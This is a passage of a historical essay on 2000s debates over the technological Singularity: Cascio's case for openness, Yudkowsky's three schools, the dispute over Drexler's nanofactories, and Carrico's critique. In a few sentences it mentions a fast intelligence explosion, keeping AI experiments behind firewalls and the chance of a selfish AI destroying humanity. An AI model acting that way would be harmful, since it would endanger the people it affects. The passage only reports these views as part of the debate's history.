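2. People who want to do harm will get hold of the knowledge anyway.
3. The same knowledge lets other people build defences, and far more people want to defend than to attack.
4. Researchers should therefore publish how these technologies work, so that millions of people can look for dangerous flaws.

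He had used this argument in April 2000 in a debate with Bill Joy, an engineer at Sun Microsystems who wanted international control of AI and nanotechnology, modeled on nuclear arms control. Cascio's main evidence came from open-source software, whose code anyone can read and repair. He also imagined air monitors that would send readings to millions of home computers, which together could identify a germ weapon faster than a few overloaded government machines.

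The third step requires defenders to act about as quickly as attackers. Programmers can distribute a software fix within hours, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and delivered. If an AI went from human level to superintelligence in days, as Yudkowsky expected, volunteers would have very little time to find a flaw. Cascio rejected the idea that the Singularity was inevitable and believed that people could choose what kind they got, but he gave little reason to think they could avoid one. He thought no nation would risk falling behind its rivals, whatever treaties it had signed. "Technology doesn't make the singularity inevitable; the need for power does", he wrote. Vinge had said much the same in 1993.

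He took this further at the Summit in September 2007, in a talk that IEET later published. He told the audience that software always carries its makers' choices, and that the most dangerous biases are the ones that seem obviously right to the programmers. He asked his listeners to imagine trusting the creators of a self-aware system who "say that they have our best interests in mind" but might mean something quite different by the phrase.

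His first proposal was an "open access" Singularity, in which people outside a self-selected group of technologists and philosophers would help decide what should happen. He argued that leaving anyone out would be "profoundly unethical" because everyone had a stake in the future. His second proposal, which he preferred but admitted was risky, was to "open source" the Singularity by publishing the code as well. Someone could accept the first proposal and reject the second, for example if they thought voters should set an AI's goals but terrorists should not be able to download it.

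Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 that a superintelligence work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer. Cascio wanted people to take part themselves, and early, because he did not think anyone could add democracy "as a bolt-on addition at the end". His plan lets people object in their own words, whereas Yudkowsky's can take account of billions who would never join a debate. But Cascio's plan needs years of public discussion before the machine exists, and he admitted he did not know how to organise it.

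### Readers who were not convinced

The blogs also drew readers who had no stake in the movement. On 23 July 2006 a computer programmer published one of the fullest sceptical replies, *Singularity, Schmingularity*. He liked the idea in novels but didn't believe technology was speeding up. Railways, electric light, cars, washing machines, television and the polio vaccine had changed daily life more than a generation earlier. He thought computers and the internet had mattered no more than television.

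The programmer made one exception, for true AI, which could speed up progress even if it were no smarter than a person, because its owners could copy it and set every copy to work on one problem. He saw no sign of one, since he thought fifty years of research had mostly removed wrong ideas about intelligence without supplying right ones. Even with AI, he expected people to resist what they didn't understand and established interests to resist what threatened them. He concluded that the Singularity would not come in his lifetime or his children's.

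His historical argument addresses Kurzweil's claim that progress accelerates, but not Good's argument about machines that design better machines. By making an exception for AI, he concedes part of Good's argument. He had to answer Good with a separate argument about human resistance, but such resistance would slow the spread of new products more than it would slow research inside a laboratory.

Other sceptics accepted the ideas but disputed the dates. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought that humans might have superintelligent AI and uploaded minds within a century, but that this was less likely than many technical people supposed. He thought the possibility was no excuse for neglecting war, poverty, disease and climate change. One blogger who went to the 2007 Summit expected "a bunch of science fiction enthusiasts" but wrote in *Robots Are Going To Take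 Over the World* (2007) that the speakers were "surprisingly grounded".

### Yudkowsky's three schools

In the short essay "Three Major Singularity Schools", Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He gave each school a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
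|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more of it than people's own experience suggests. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and perhaps the futurist Alvin Toffler |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be stranger than most science fiction. | Only a mind at least as intelligent could predict what a superhuman mind will do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
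| Intelligence Explosion | Minds smarter than any human can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, and intelligence surges far past the human level before it meets a physical limit. | I. J. Good and Yudkowsky himself |

In the last strong claim, Yudkowsky wrote that the cycle "goes FOOM". "Foom" later became the usual slang for one AI system's very fast, local rise to superintelligence.

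He thought the core claims supported one another but the strong claims tended to conflict, and gave the example of someone who uses Moore's Law to make predictions about 2099. The core claims could all hold together, with the world of 2099 differing from that of 2007 far more than 2007 differed from 1915, partly because machines had become smarter than people and partly because they had improved themselves.

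The strong claims give three incompatible answers about the same year:

- **Accelerating Change gives a number.** According to the formula that Kurzweil fitted to 49 machines, $1,000 will buy about 3 × 10⁵⁷ calculations per second in 2099. That is more than 10⁴¹ times his estimate for a human brain.
- **Intelligence Explosion makes the number far too late.** At the 2007 Summit Yudkowsky worked out that a mind a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. If such minds took over research in 2029, Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, they would have 70 million years of thinking time before 2099. They would reach any possible level of computing power long before the curve did.
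- **Event Horizon allows no number.** Superhuman minds would decide what to build, and no human could guess their decisions.

Human engineers designed all 49 machines, so the data cannot show that Kurzweil's curve will keep its shape once computers do the engineering. Kurzweil could answer that his curve already includes feedback, because he assumed that faster computers help people design the next ones, but in that kind of feedback people still do the designing.

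The strong Event Horizon claim also conflicts with the Intelligence Explosion, which includes a prediction that a superhuman mind will improve itself until it meets a physical limit. Yudkowsky illustrated the Event Horizon with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Nobody can predict its moves without playing as well as it does, but even a weak player can predict that it will win. A person might likewise know the outcome of a superintelligence's plans without knowing the steps, provided they knew what it was trying to achieve.

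*Against The Singularity*, an undated critique, raises a different objection to the Event Horizon. It argues that the distant future has always been hard to predict, so the horizon of prediction recedes as people approach it and does not mark any particular event. This objection works against the general claim that fast change makes the future unpredictable, but less well against Vinge, who tied the horizon to one event, the arrival of smarter minds.

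Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, an article for *Reason*, reported that Google's research director, Peter Norvig, told the 2007 Summit he saw no acceleration in the growth of the world economy or of life expectancy. Kurzweil replied that economic figures ignore how much better products have become. An Apple II computer with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 money, while a new low-end iMac cost $1,149 in 2007. The dispute concerned only Accelerating Change, one of the meanings on Yudkowsky's list, because an intelligence explosion could begin in a slowly growing economy.

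Yudkowsky mentioned a "dreaded fourth meaning", Apocalyptism, which he thought people invented after reading a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity. It was the belief that "crazy nerds" expect some huge, unspecified event. The Institute had contributed to the confusion when the publicity for the 2006 Summit copied Kurzweil's definition from his book, including the statement that truly understanding the Singularity "inherently changes one's view of life". The 2007 publicity used the same words. *Singularity Summit in San Francisco 8,9 September 2007* (2007), a blog post from that July, quoted them and remarked how much they sounded like a religious conversion.

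### When the scheme began

In July 2007, the blogger writing about the Summit used Kurzweil's definition, and Dvorsky wrote of "pre-Singularity" civilisations in space as if the word had one plain meaning. The posts from that month do not mention the three schools. The earliest dated use is from the Summit of 8 and 9 September, where Yudkowsky gave a talk titled "Introducing the 'Singularity': Three Major Schools of Thought". The visitor who found the speakers grounded tagged a post of 8 September "event horizon", and Bailey described all three schools in his article three days later. The Institute published the essay on its blog on 30 September, according to MIRI's archive.

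Yudkowsky probably did not invent the grouping. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist and transhumanist who worked with Nick Bostrom at Oxford, credited it to a text Bostrom wrote in 1998. Sandberg's paper, *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), cited Yudkowsky only for discussing it. But Yudkowsky separated the modest claims from the strong ones and gave other bloggers something easy to cite.

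### The argument of 2009

They cited it often in early 2009, when Kurzweil announced Singularity University, a teaching institution in Silicon Valley. Critics mocked the project, and Anissimov responded that there were three schools and that Kurzweil represented only one of them. Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* quoted him at length. He felt closer to the other two schools, which treated superintelligence as a milestone in its own right. "Is technology speeding up, slowing down, staying still, or moving sideways? Doesn't matter", he wrote. He judged any technology mainly by whether it helped to create a superintelligence and whether that superintelligence would be friendly, and he called the rest "just decoration".

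Sandberg's paper includes a simple model that supports the first of these remarks. Suppose machine intelligence starts at 0 and gains one point a year, while all humans stay between 95 and 100. The machines would seem stupid for 95 years and then pass everybody in the next five. The change would look sudden, even though the growth is steady, because people are better at noticing differences in intelligence near their own level than far below it.

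Anissimov's second remark drew the objections. A commenter at Futurismic asked whether a cure for AIDS was irrelevant to humanity's future. Another thought most Singularitarians expected humans to lose the Earth within a day of the first superintelligence, as though a mind needed no physical means to act. He wanted to keep such experiments behind firewalls, much like the confinement Vinge had distrusted. Anissimov didn't assume that humans would suffer. He thought people expected subjugation because human tribes had always fought, and a designed mind need not share that history. If it did turn out selfish, though, "we would likely be destroyed before we even knew what happened".

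On 11 February 2009 a sceptical blogger ranked the schools in the reverse of Anissimov's order in *What I think of the three kinds of technological singularity*. He considered Accelerating Change the most reasonable, because it matched people's experience of technology. He called the Event Horizon "flakier", since nobody could foresee all the effects of ordinary inventions either. He thought the Intelligence Explosion flakier still, arguing that even a very intelligent mind does not necessarily understand how it works, and that pure thought accounts for only a small part of science. Einstein could work out relativity mostly by thinking, but Darwin needed long observation and Faraday needed apparatus.

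Experiments take time, which is a good reason to expect limits on the speed of an intelligence explosion. It is a weaker reason to expect no explosion, since much of the work of improving an AI is writing and testing programs, which a computer can do quickly without a laboratory.

Sandberg presented his paper at a conference on general AI that year, and he found not three meanings but nine. He agreed that the three schools were the main groups. One of the others was the inflexion point, the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. The Extropians had once defined the Singularity this way, and Yudkowsky had dismissed the definition because it had no argument behind it. Sandberg supplied one. If there are only so many useful facts about nature, each discovery leaves fewer to find, and knowledge X grows according to

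dX/dt = r(K − X)X

where K is everything knowable and r is a constant. Growth is nearly exponential at first and is fastest when X is half of K. On this account the Singularity would come when people had learned half of all there is to know.

Sandberg also recommended asking whether a singularity is local or global and how fast it is. People in the same school can disagree on these questions. For example, two believers in an intelligence explosion can disagree about whether it takes place in one place or across the whole economy. In July 2009 Mike Treder, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, was still comparing the competing definitions for IEET's readers.

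Yudkowsky's version has lasted longest. LessWrong, a discussion site he started in 2009, still defines the Singularity by the three schools, and the *FAI FAQ draft*, on Friendly AI, adopted the same meanings.

### What survives of the blogs

Anissimov was one of the most prolific of these bloggers, but his posts are now hard to find outside web archives, and many readers know them only from quotations. His 2009 post on the schools survives largely in Futurismic's extracts. In 2011 Kyle Munkittrick, who had lost his faith in the Singularity, quoted another, "Yes, The Singularity is the Single Biggest Threat to Humanity". Critics and editors tend to quote the most striking lines, so Anissimov may now seem more extreme than he did to regular readers. Posts like the one Wood praised, in which Anissimov gently chided careless believers, are less likely to be quoted.

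Some of the loss was technical. A writer for The New Atlantis, a magazine often critical of transhumanism, reported that malicious software had infected the server of Anissimov's blog. By his account, Anissimov edited a post about the problem several times without saying so and then deleted it, so nobody can check the account against the original. Other texts survive as copies elsewhere. Anissimov's site hosted the transcript of a 2007 Summit talk by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who also posted it on his own site (Omohundro 2007, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*).

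The copy of Cascio's 2004 essay on IEET's site breaks off mid-sentence in two places. The SL4 mailing list archive, which includes the August 2007 notice *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007), is now on a different host. The comments at Fight Aging! still include the passages Kip quoted from the Institute's old website to win an argument in 2006, and Emerson's admission that the website was out of date.

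## 2003 to 2009: the nanotechnology writers and the dispute over molecular manufacturing

Some writers in the same circle thought a new kind of factory might change the world just as suddenly, without any superhuman mind. The idea came from Eric Drexler, who introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s and explained it in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Companies later applied the word to wrinkle-free clothes and better sunscreens, so Drexler renamed his proposal molecular manufacturing.

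### The nanofactory

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and react when the right ones happen to collide. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine holds each reactive molecule and presses it against an exact spot on the object being built, so that a bond forms only there. In *Engines of Creation*, microscopic devices called assemblers would do this work and also build copies of themselves. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) instead put the machinery inside a factory that could stand on a desk. Conveyors carry simple molecules to tiny devices that bond them into parts, and larger devices join the parts into bigger ones until the product is big enough to pick up. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes letters in which Drexler insisted that such a factory contains "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots".

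Drexler expected small machines to be very fast. If engineers make a moving part a million times smaller, it can repeat its motion a million times as often, and each kilogram of machinery produces a million times as much. Even so, a single device would be too slow to build anything large. The physicist Richard Jones, Drexler's most persistent critic, gave the example of a replacement pancreas, which has at least 80 billion cells of about 10¹⁴ atoms each (Jones 2008, *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*). At a million atoms per second, the rate Drexler assumed, one device would need about 250 billion years to build it. Finishing in three hours would take roughly 800 trillion devices.

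Drexler argued that factories would build more factories. If every factory makes one copy of itself in a fixed time, one factory becomes 2ⁿ after n rounds. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology told journalists that a nanofactory could duplicate itself "in about an hour", though only on command. Drexler's estimate was less than 10⁴ seconds (about two hours and 47 minutes), according to *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

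| Rounds | Number of factories | Time at one hour per round | Time at 10⁴ seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 hours | 28 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million | 20 hours | 2.3 days |
| 33 | about 8.6 billion | 33 hours | 3.8 days |

Thirty-three rounds would give everyone now alive a factory, but materials and power would run short first. If each factory weighed ten kilograms, the last round alone would need 43 million tonnes of raw material. The Center's founders, Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, allowed for this by saying that someone could build as many factories "as you have the resources for". They spoke of thousands in a day, which takes about twelve rounds.

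This growth differs from an intelligence explosion because each factory is no better than the one that built it, so the doubling time stays the same and the curve never becomes infinite. The difference would hardly matter to a government with a few days to react. Either kind of change could also set off the other. Yudkowsky had expected a superintelligence to invent nanotechnology within days. In the other direction, *Nanosystems* described computers that would perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second for each watt of power. Kurzweil estimated that a whole human brain runs at about that speed, so a 100-watt computer would match a hundred brains in raw speed.

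### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

Treder and Phoenix founded the Center in December 2002 and ran it as volunteers. They wrote the blog Responsible Nanotechnology, and in April 2003 they published a report on eleven risks and possible solutions, which KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003) summarised. Three years later Cascio (2006), in *Revolution in a Box*, asked them for their top concerns. They named these dangers:

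- **An arms race.** A medium-sized country that had the technology to itself would become a superpower, perhaps the only one. They expected the race to be less stable than the nuclear one.
- **Great power in few hands.** Criminals and other small groups could make advanced automated weapons, and policing them could destroy civil rights.
- **Economic upheaval.** Cheap production would threaten jobs in manufacturing, transport and mining.
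- **Environmental damage.** People might use far more energy once products such as supersonic aircraft became cheap.
- **Unnecessary restrictions.** Secrecy, patents or excessive regulation could deny the technology to people whose lives it would save.

Repeated doubling may be one reason for the instability. If factories copy themselves every hour, a country that starts ten hours after its rival has about a thousandth as many factories, until one of the countries runs out of materials.

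Cascio pointed out in the interview that a surveillance system or a spacecraft also needs design work, power and testing. Treder and Phoenix replied that much of today's development time goes into avoiding expensive mistakes, and that engineers who could build a new unmanned spacecraft every day would learn much faster. They agreed only partly with his case for openness. They thought publishing everything could help hobbyists and criminals do harm, but that banning open designs while illegal factories circulated would be about as dangerous and would leave fewer people working on defences.

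In August 2005 the Center set up a task force, which grew to more than 60 members, including Cascio. Its first eleven essays appeared in the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions* on 27 March 2006. *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006), the Center's announcement, lists the authors, many of whom belonged to the Singularity movement. Kurzweil wrote about the dangers of nanotechnology and defences against them, J. Storrs Hall asked whether AI was near a "takeoff point", and Robert Freitas, who designed medical nanorobots on paper, asked whether molecular manufacturing was too dangerous to allow.

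The Center's urgency came from how soon it expected molecular manufacturing to arrive. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) reported that Phoenix saw "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades and thought it might take only ten years. In *A Time to Prepare* (2005), Treder wrote that it might arrive by 2010, probably would by 2015 and almost certainly would by 2020.

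Around the end of 2006 he and Phoenix considered a much later date in a blog post titled "No Replicators Until 2075?". Treder argued that if too many people expected to wait 50 or 100 years, the technology would almost certainly catch the world unprepared, and the reaction could be chaotic. His argument is about which mistake would be worse, and it doesn't show that 2075 is wrong. It is a good reason for a few people to study the problem early, but a weaker one for governments to spend large sums on it.

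Jones distrusted this kind of reasoning. In a 2008 essay on his blog, Soft Machines, he drew on the philosopher Alfred Nordmann to argue that when nobody can prove an invention breaks the laws of nature, people call it irresponsible to ignore its consequences, and that discussing those consequences makes the invention seem more credible. Jones called the Center and the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded in 1986, "advocacy organisations" for Drexler's ideas. The Center had described itself as a "research and advocacy organization" in 2006, although it advocated controlling the technology as well as developing it.

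### Early policy or safe AI first

The Singularity Institute feared the same weapons but wanted a friendly superintelligence to arrive first and deal with such dangers. Yudkowsky still wanted this after he came to see AI itself as a danger. Treder and Phoenix wanted governments to prepare for nanotechnology directly. Their *Small Machines, Big Choices* listed "radically enhanced intelligences" among the dangers and argued that these dangers might require international regulation.

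The nanotechnology writers' plan could work without anyone solving the problem of AI's goals, but rival governments would have to cooperate even though each could gain by cheating first. The Institute's plan needed only one capable group, but that group would have to solve the problem of AI's goals, and nobody knew how. The order also mattered, because if nanofactories came first and made computing nearly free, careless people could afford to build AI too.

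Anissimov, who worked with both groups, thought the Foresight Institute was too relaxed and summed up its position as "we'll figure these things out as we go". The institute protested in *Replicating nanofactories redux* that it had existed since 1986 to consider exactly these questions.

### Drexler and Smalley

All these plans assumed that the factory could work. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize in 1996, thought it could not. Reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had drawn him into nanotechnology, but he feared that talk of runaway robots would frighten the public out of paying for research.

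Smalley raised two objections to the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that to control a reaction, an assembler would need a finger for every atom involved, and there would be no room for so many ("fat fingers"). The atoms would also stick to the fingers and could not be released ("sticky fingers"). Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. His devices would hold whole molecules, much as an enzyme does, and the atoms inside a molecule stay attached to their neighbours without being held individually.

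*Chemical & Engineering News* printed the letter on 1 December 2003 with three more. Smalley now objected that an assembler working like an enzyme would need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern industry. If it worked without water, he argued, chemists had missed "a vast area of chemistry" for centuries. Drexler answered that his factory was mechanical, not biological. Its machines would bring molecules together in a chosen position and keep unwanted ones apart, which would prevent most side reactions. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the position or the ingredients, or make something else.

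In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together does not make them react the way you want, any more than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love. He had seen no convincing evidence that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work.

Drexler made the stronger case in the first part of the exchange, because Smalley had refuted a machine that was not in Drexler's technical work. Smalley's choice between water-based chemistry and an unknown one was also too narrow, since manufacturers already grow diamond from gases. But Smalley's last question, how many reactions would work, was a good one, and Drexler could answer it only with theoretical calculations.

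Supporters on each side thought the result was obvious. KurzweilAI's *CRN analyzes Drexler-Smalley debate* (2003) reported Phoenix's conclusion that Smalley had "failed to show why MNT [molecular nanotechnology] cannot work as Drexler asserts." The journalist Howard Lovy wrote in Nanobot's *Clash of the Nanotech Titans* (2003) that Drexler's followers considered Smalley a dinosaur, and that Smalley sounded like a professor scolding a student. The New Atlantis claimed in 2004 that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. Smalley died in October 2005.

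### "Matter is not digital"

By then Jones had begun a more patient criticism at his blog, Soft Machines. He agreed that "radical nanotechnology" was possible, because living cells are full of molecular machines, but he thought Drexler had chosen the wrong kind. In posts from early 2005, now archived with Soft Machines' *Quotations for the week*, he considered a comparison Drexler had made between a nanofactory and a general-purpose computer:

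1. One computer can handle spreadsheets, music and films because all of them reduce to ones and zeros.
2. A general-purpose factory would likewise need a few simple operations from which it could build everything.
3. Simple operations are easiest to achieve with very few materials, ideally one, and diamond is the best candidate.
4. Diamond is strong, but it is a poor material for solar cells and probably for medical devices, so one material will not do.

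He concluded that "Matter is not digital."

Christine Peterson, the other founder of the Foresight Institute, answered on its blog, Nanodot, in *Debate with Soft Machines continues*. She wrote that atoms are digital in the sense that matters, because they come in separate kinds and not on a continuous scale, and she saw no reason why a simple code should require a single material. Phoenix argued on the Center's blog that atoms "snap" into place as they bond, just as a transistor settles into one of two states, so small errors disappear instead of adding up. He expected an efficient system to use only a few materials, but thought these would be enough for most products.

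Jones replied that all the transistors in a chip are alike but chemical bonds are not. A bond at the edge of a surface behaves differently from one in the middle, so an operation that works in one place may fail in another, and engineers would have to perfect each operation separately. Peterson was right that atoms come in discrete kinds, but programmers also rely on being able to change one bit the same way whatever its neighbours are. Jones had given a detailed reason for Smalley's short list. His objection limits what a nanofactory could make but does not rule one out.

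Phoenix also debated mechanosynthesis at length with Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who works with single atoms. They disagreed partly about what would count as success. Phoenix was willing to try a different approach if the first one failed, whereas Moriarty wanted evidence for the particular reactions that Drexler's design needed. Jones sided with Moriarty, arguing that someone committed to diamond machinery cannot treat progress on another method as support for diamond machinery.

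### The 2008 article and its critics

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published Jones's *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture* in a special issue on the Singularity. Jones did not expect the research then under way to produce the singularitarians' future in this century. He mainly disputed the argument from biology, which Anissimov had made in a 2007 comment preserved on Amor Mundi (2007), a blog critical of transhumanism. Anissimov asked how living organisms could fail to support Drexler when "all he is really talking about are artificial, programmable ribosomes". Ribosomes are the machines in cells that build proteins from genetic instructions.

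Jones agreed that the ribosome proves molecules can assemble complex things, but it doesn't work like a machine tool. Proteins are soft, fold themselves into shape and use the constant jostling of surrounding molecules. Drexler's gears would have to be stiff and resist that jostling. Jones thought discoveries since 1992 about how cells work had made biology weaker evidence for Drexler's ideas than it once seemed.

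Anissimov replied on Accelerating Future, and Wood thought the reply refuted Jones step by step. Jones said in *Nanotechnology and the singularitarians*, on Soft Machines, that Anissimov had missed the central argument. Anissimov answered in the comments that he understood it but still thought mechanical nanotechnology "probably possible". He also complained that Jones kept attacking Kurzweil, who was easier to argue with, and insisted that he himself was not relying on a superintelligence to solve the problems.

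Jones and Anissimov's most useful disagreement was about cost. Jones suggested that mechanosynthesis might work only in extreme cold and a near-perfect vacuum. Anissimov thought this would not be a great obstacle if nanofactories could make the refrigerators and pumps for the price of raw materials. Jones objected that the price of advanced equipment mostly reflects the cost of developing it, which keeps rising in the chip industry. Anissimov answered that chip equipment is expensive because it cannot copy itself. He was right about later copies, since billions of factories could share the development cost. But somebody would have to pay to develop the first factory before knowing whether it would work.

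Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, sent the magazine a letter with nine objections, which it did not print. Ralph Merkle was a computer scientist who had worked on mechanosynthesis with Freitas. Jones answered all nine on his blog the next year. These were the main ones:

| Problem | Freitas and Merkle | Jones |
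|---|---|---|
| Proteins stick to a robot in the body | Chemists can make surfaces that resist this. | The coatings work much less well in the body than in the laboratory. |
| Jostling by nearby molecules | Biological motors need it, but diamond ones do not. | It would disrupt a diamond motor, and nobody can stop it in a living body. |
| Debris jams the gears | The gears would sit in sealed housings. | The robot must still exchange molecules with the body, and nobody has a convincing design for the openings. |
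| Diamond surfaces turn into graphite | Most do not, if other atoms cap their loose bonds. | Simulations found that some tiny capped crystals rearrange anyway, so each shape needs checking. |
| Friction | Rigid surfaces whose atoms do not line up slide almost freely. | Such small diamond parts would be rather floppy, and nobody had shown that this would not matter. |

Jones admitted that "none of my objections amounts to a proof of physical impossibility", but added that something the laws of physics allow may still be unlikely. The two sides also disagreed about how much relevant research had been done. Freitas and Merkle wrote that there had been "zero years" of intense work on diamond machinery, whereas Jones included two decades of experiments in which scientists had moved single atoms. Counting those experiments makes the lack of a working device stronger evidence against Drexler's ideas.

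### What anyone has built since

Nobody has built a nanofactory, and all three of Treder's dates have passed. Phoenix's longest estimate, three decades, runs to 2033. In February 2005 Phoenix presented an early version of his paper *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (2005) to a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. The committee found no specific error in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or versatile such factories would be. It recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence in peer-reviewed journals that such machines were possible.

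When GiveWell reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2015, it found no scientific consensus on whether it was feasible and no accepted proof either way. Most of the people it interviewed thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was plausible. Drexler and Phoenix thought a version powerful enough to be dangerous might take only a decade, given enough money and agreement on the method, while Jones, Moriarty and a third scientist expected it to take longer. The American government was then spending more than $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology, but none of it on a focused effort to build Drexler's factory. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Freitas and Merkle worked, had an income of $2,194 in 2013.

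The two sides had also moved closer. Drexler told GiveWell that his proposal did not include a universal assembler that could make any possible object, and that a runaway self-copying machine could not arise by accident. He now preferred to begin with soft biological molecules in solution and use them to build harder machinery in stages. The first stage would take place in the kind of wet environment Smalley had thought necessary. Jones doubted that anyone could get from soft machines to hard ones.

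The soft route has produced more since then. Three chemists shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for building molecular machines, and David Baker won half of the 2024 prize for designing new proteins by computer. Researchers can also place single atoms on a surface, and a group in Japan had done this with silicon by 1994. But they use a microscope vastly larger than the atoms, so the method is far too slow for manufacturing.

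Some people still defend Drexler's original design. In *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a LessWrong discussion of Jones's criticisms, one commenter points out that scanning probe microscopes have held their tips in place with atomic precision for decades, at room temperature. This is a good answer to the objection that heat makes such precision impossible, but it leaves open whether a machine with millions of moving parts could maintain it. Rintamaki (2024) reviewed Drexler's book in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* and hoped to repeat one laboratory experiment within three months, a schedule he called "very, very, very, very ambitious".

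## 2004 to 2011: critics who called the Singularity a religion or a politics

Richard Jones argued with the nanotechnology writers about bonds and friction. Other critics of those years were more interested in the believers, who reminded them of people waiting for heaven, or in the politics behind the forecasts. The science journalist John Horgan ran these complaints together when he called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality. Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, asked Yudkowsky why he was wrong to say so. His description contains three separate objections:

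- **The claims are false.** No intelligence explosion is coming, or not for a very long time.
- **The believers are badly motivated.** They expect a Singularity because they fear death or want to escape ordinary life.
- **The talk does harm.** It draws attention and money away from real problems, or encourages bad politics.

Evidence for one of these objections gives little support to the other two. Someone who is terrified of death can still make a correct forecast, and a correct forecast can still do harm if people react to it badly.

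### Carrico's "superlative" technology

Dale Carrico, a teacher with a doctorate in rhetoric, wrote the blog Amor Mundi. He favoured public investment in science and people's freedom to choose experimental medicine, and he thought it meaningless to be for or against technology in general. He attacked what he called "superlative" talk, which treats technology as a force with a life of its own and gives it sublime significance. In *A Superlative Schema* (2007) he matched three futurist promises with three traditional attributes of God, and with the ordinary work he thought people should value instead.

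| Attribute of God | Futurist promise | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Knowledge that people test together in science, law and elsewhere |
| Omnipotence | Vastly greater powers, above all a very long life | Healthcare and public policy that rest on consent |
| Omnibenevolence | Abundance for everyone | Public investment, private enterprise and shared problem-solving |

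Carrico argued that each promise gets its emotional force from the attribute of God and its real content from the ordinary counterpart. A thousand-year life excites people much as heaven does, but any longer life they get will come from medicine that somebody has to pay for and regulate. He also thought the promises inherited an old contradiction, that a being that can do anything would seem unable to know everything in advance, since it could always do something else. This part of the argument is weak because a superintelligence only has to be much better than the best human minds, so the paradoxes of infinite power don't apply to it.

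His main concern was politics. In *Still More on Superlativity*, a post of 28 September 2007, he wrote that superlative talk has its real effects in the present. He thought it replaced complicated social questions with simple trends, encouraged fear that served militarism, and taught people that a technical elite should make decisions.

### The exchange of autumn 2007

Carrico wrote that post in answer to Nick Tarleton, who defended the Singularitarians in the comments. Tarleton thought Carrico had overlooked how much a small group with advanced AI or molecular manufacturing could do without society's cooperation. He argued that whether a small team could get that far was largely a technical question, and that studying how people talk would not answer it. Carrico agreed that sudden shifts in power were important, as he had told Anissimov earlier. But he didn't believe a marginal group could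 bring about the future it wanted by its own efforts. He also complained that demands for technical debate kept everyone's attention on the far future.

Tarleton was right that his question needed a technical answer. Another commenter suggested a way to recognise one by asking which developments in AI would justify serious work on safety. The suggestions included translation better than that of nine in ten human translators, object recognition better than a person's, readable proofs of major open problems in mathematics, and a simulated mouse brain that could run a mouse's body. A regular commenter called jimf, who sided with Carrico, agreed that several of these would be "pretty interesting developments". By 2015 computers had beaten the human score on a standard test of object recognition, and AI systems now prove some open problems in mathematics, but nobody has simulated a whole mouse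 brain that can run a mouse's body.

On 3 October a commenter whom the others addressed as "Utilitarian" posted a ten-point summary of Carrico's views under *The Superlative Summary* (2007), with a response to each. Carrico replied to several. The points most useful for locating the disagreement were these:

| Subject | "Utilitarian" | Carrico |
|---|---|---|
| Literal immortality and an economy without scarcity | Agreed with Carrico that both are radically unlikely | Thought them impossible in principle |
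| Superintelligent AI within 25, 50 or 1,000 years | Rated it likelier than Carrico did, but less likely than many transhumanists did | Refused to discuss dates until its advocates knew what "intelligent" means |
| Existential risk | Accepted Bostrom's argument for giving it priority over present well-being | Welcomed public debate about it, but thought futurists' talk of it favoured police power and military spending |
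| Democracy | Suspected that Carrico was criticising people for not sharing his politics | Wanted everyone affected by a technology to have a say in it |

The disagreement in the second row is about probability, and those in the last two are mostly about values. Someone could share all of Carrico's politics and still think superintelligence likely. Carrico refused to answer the technical question, but further down the same comment he did answer it, calling two ways of arriving at advanced AI "sufficiently close to zero probability" that comparing them was pointless. He gave no technical argument for this.

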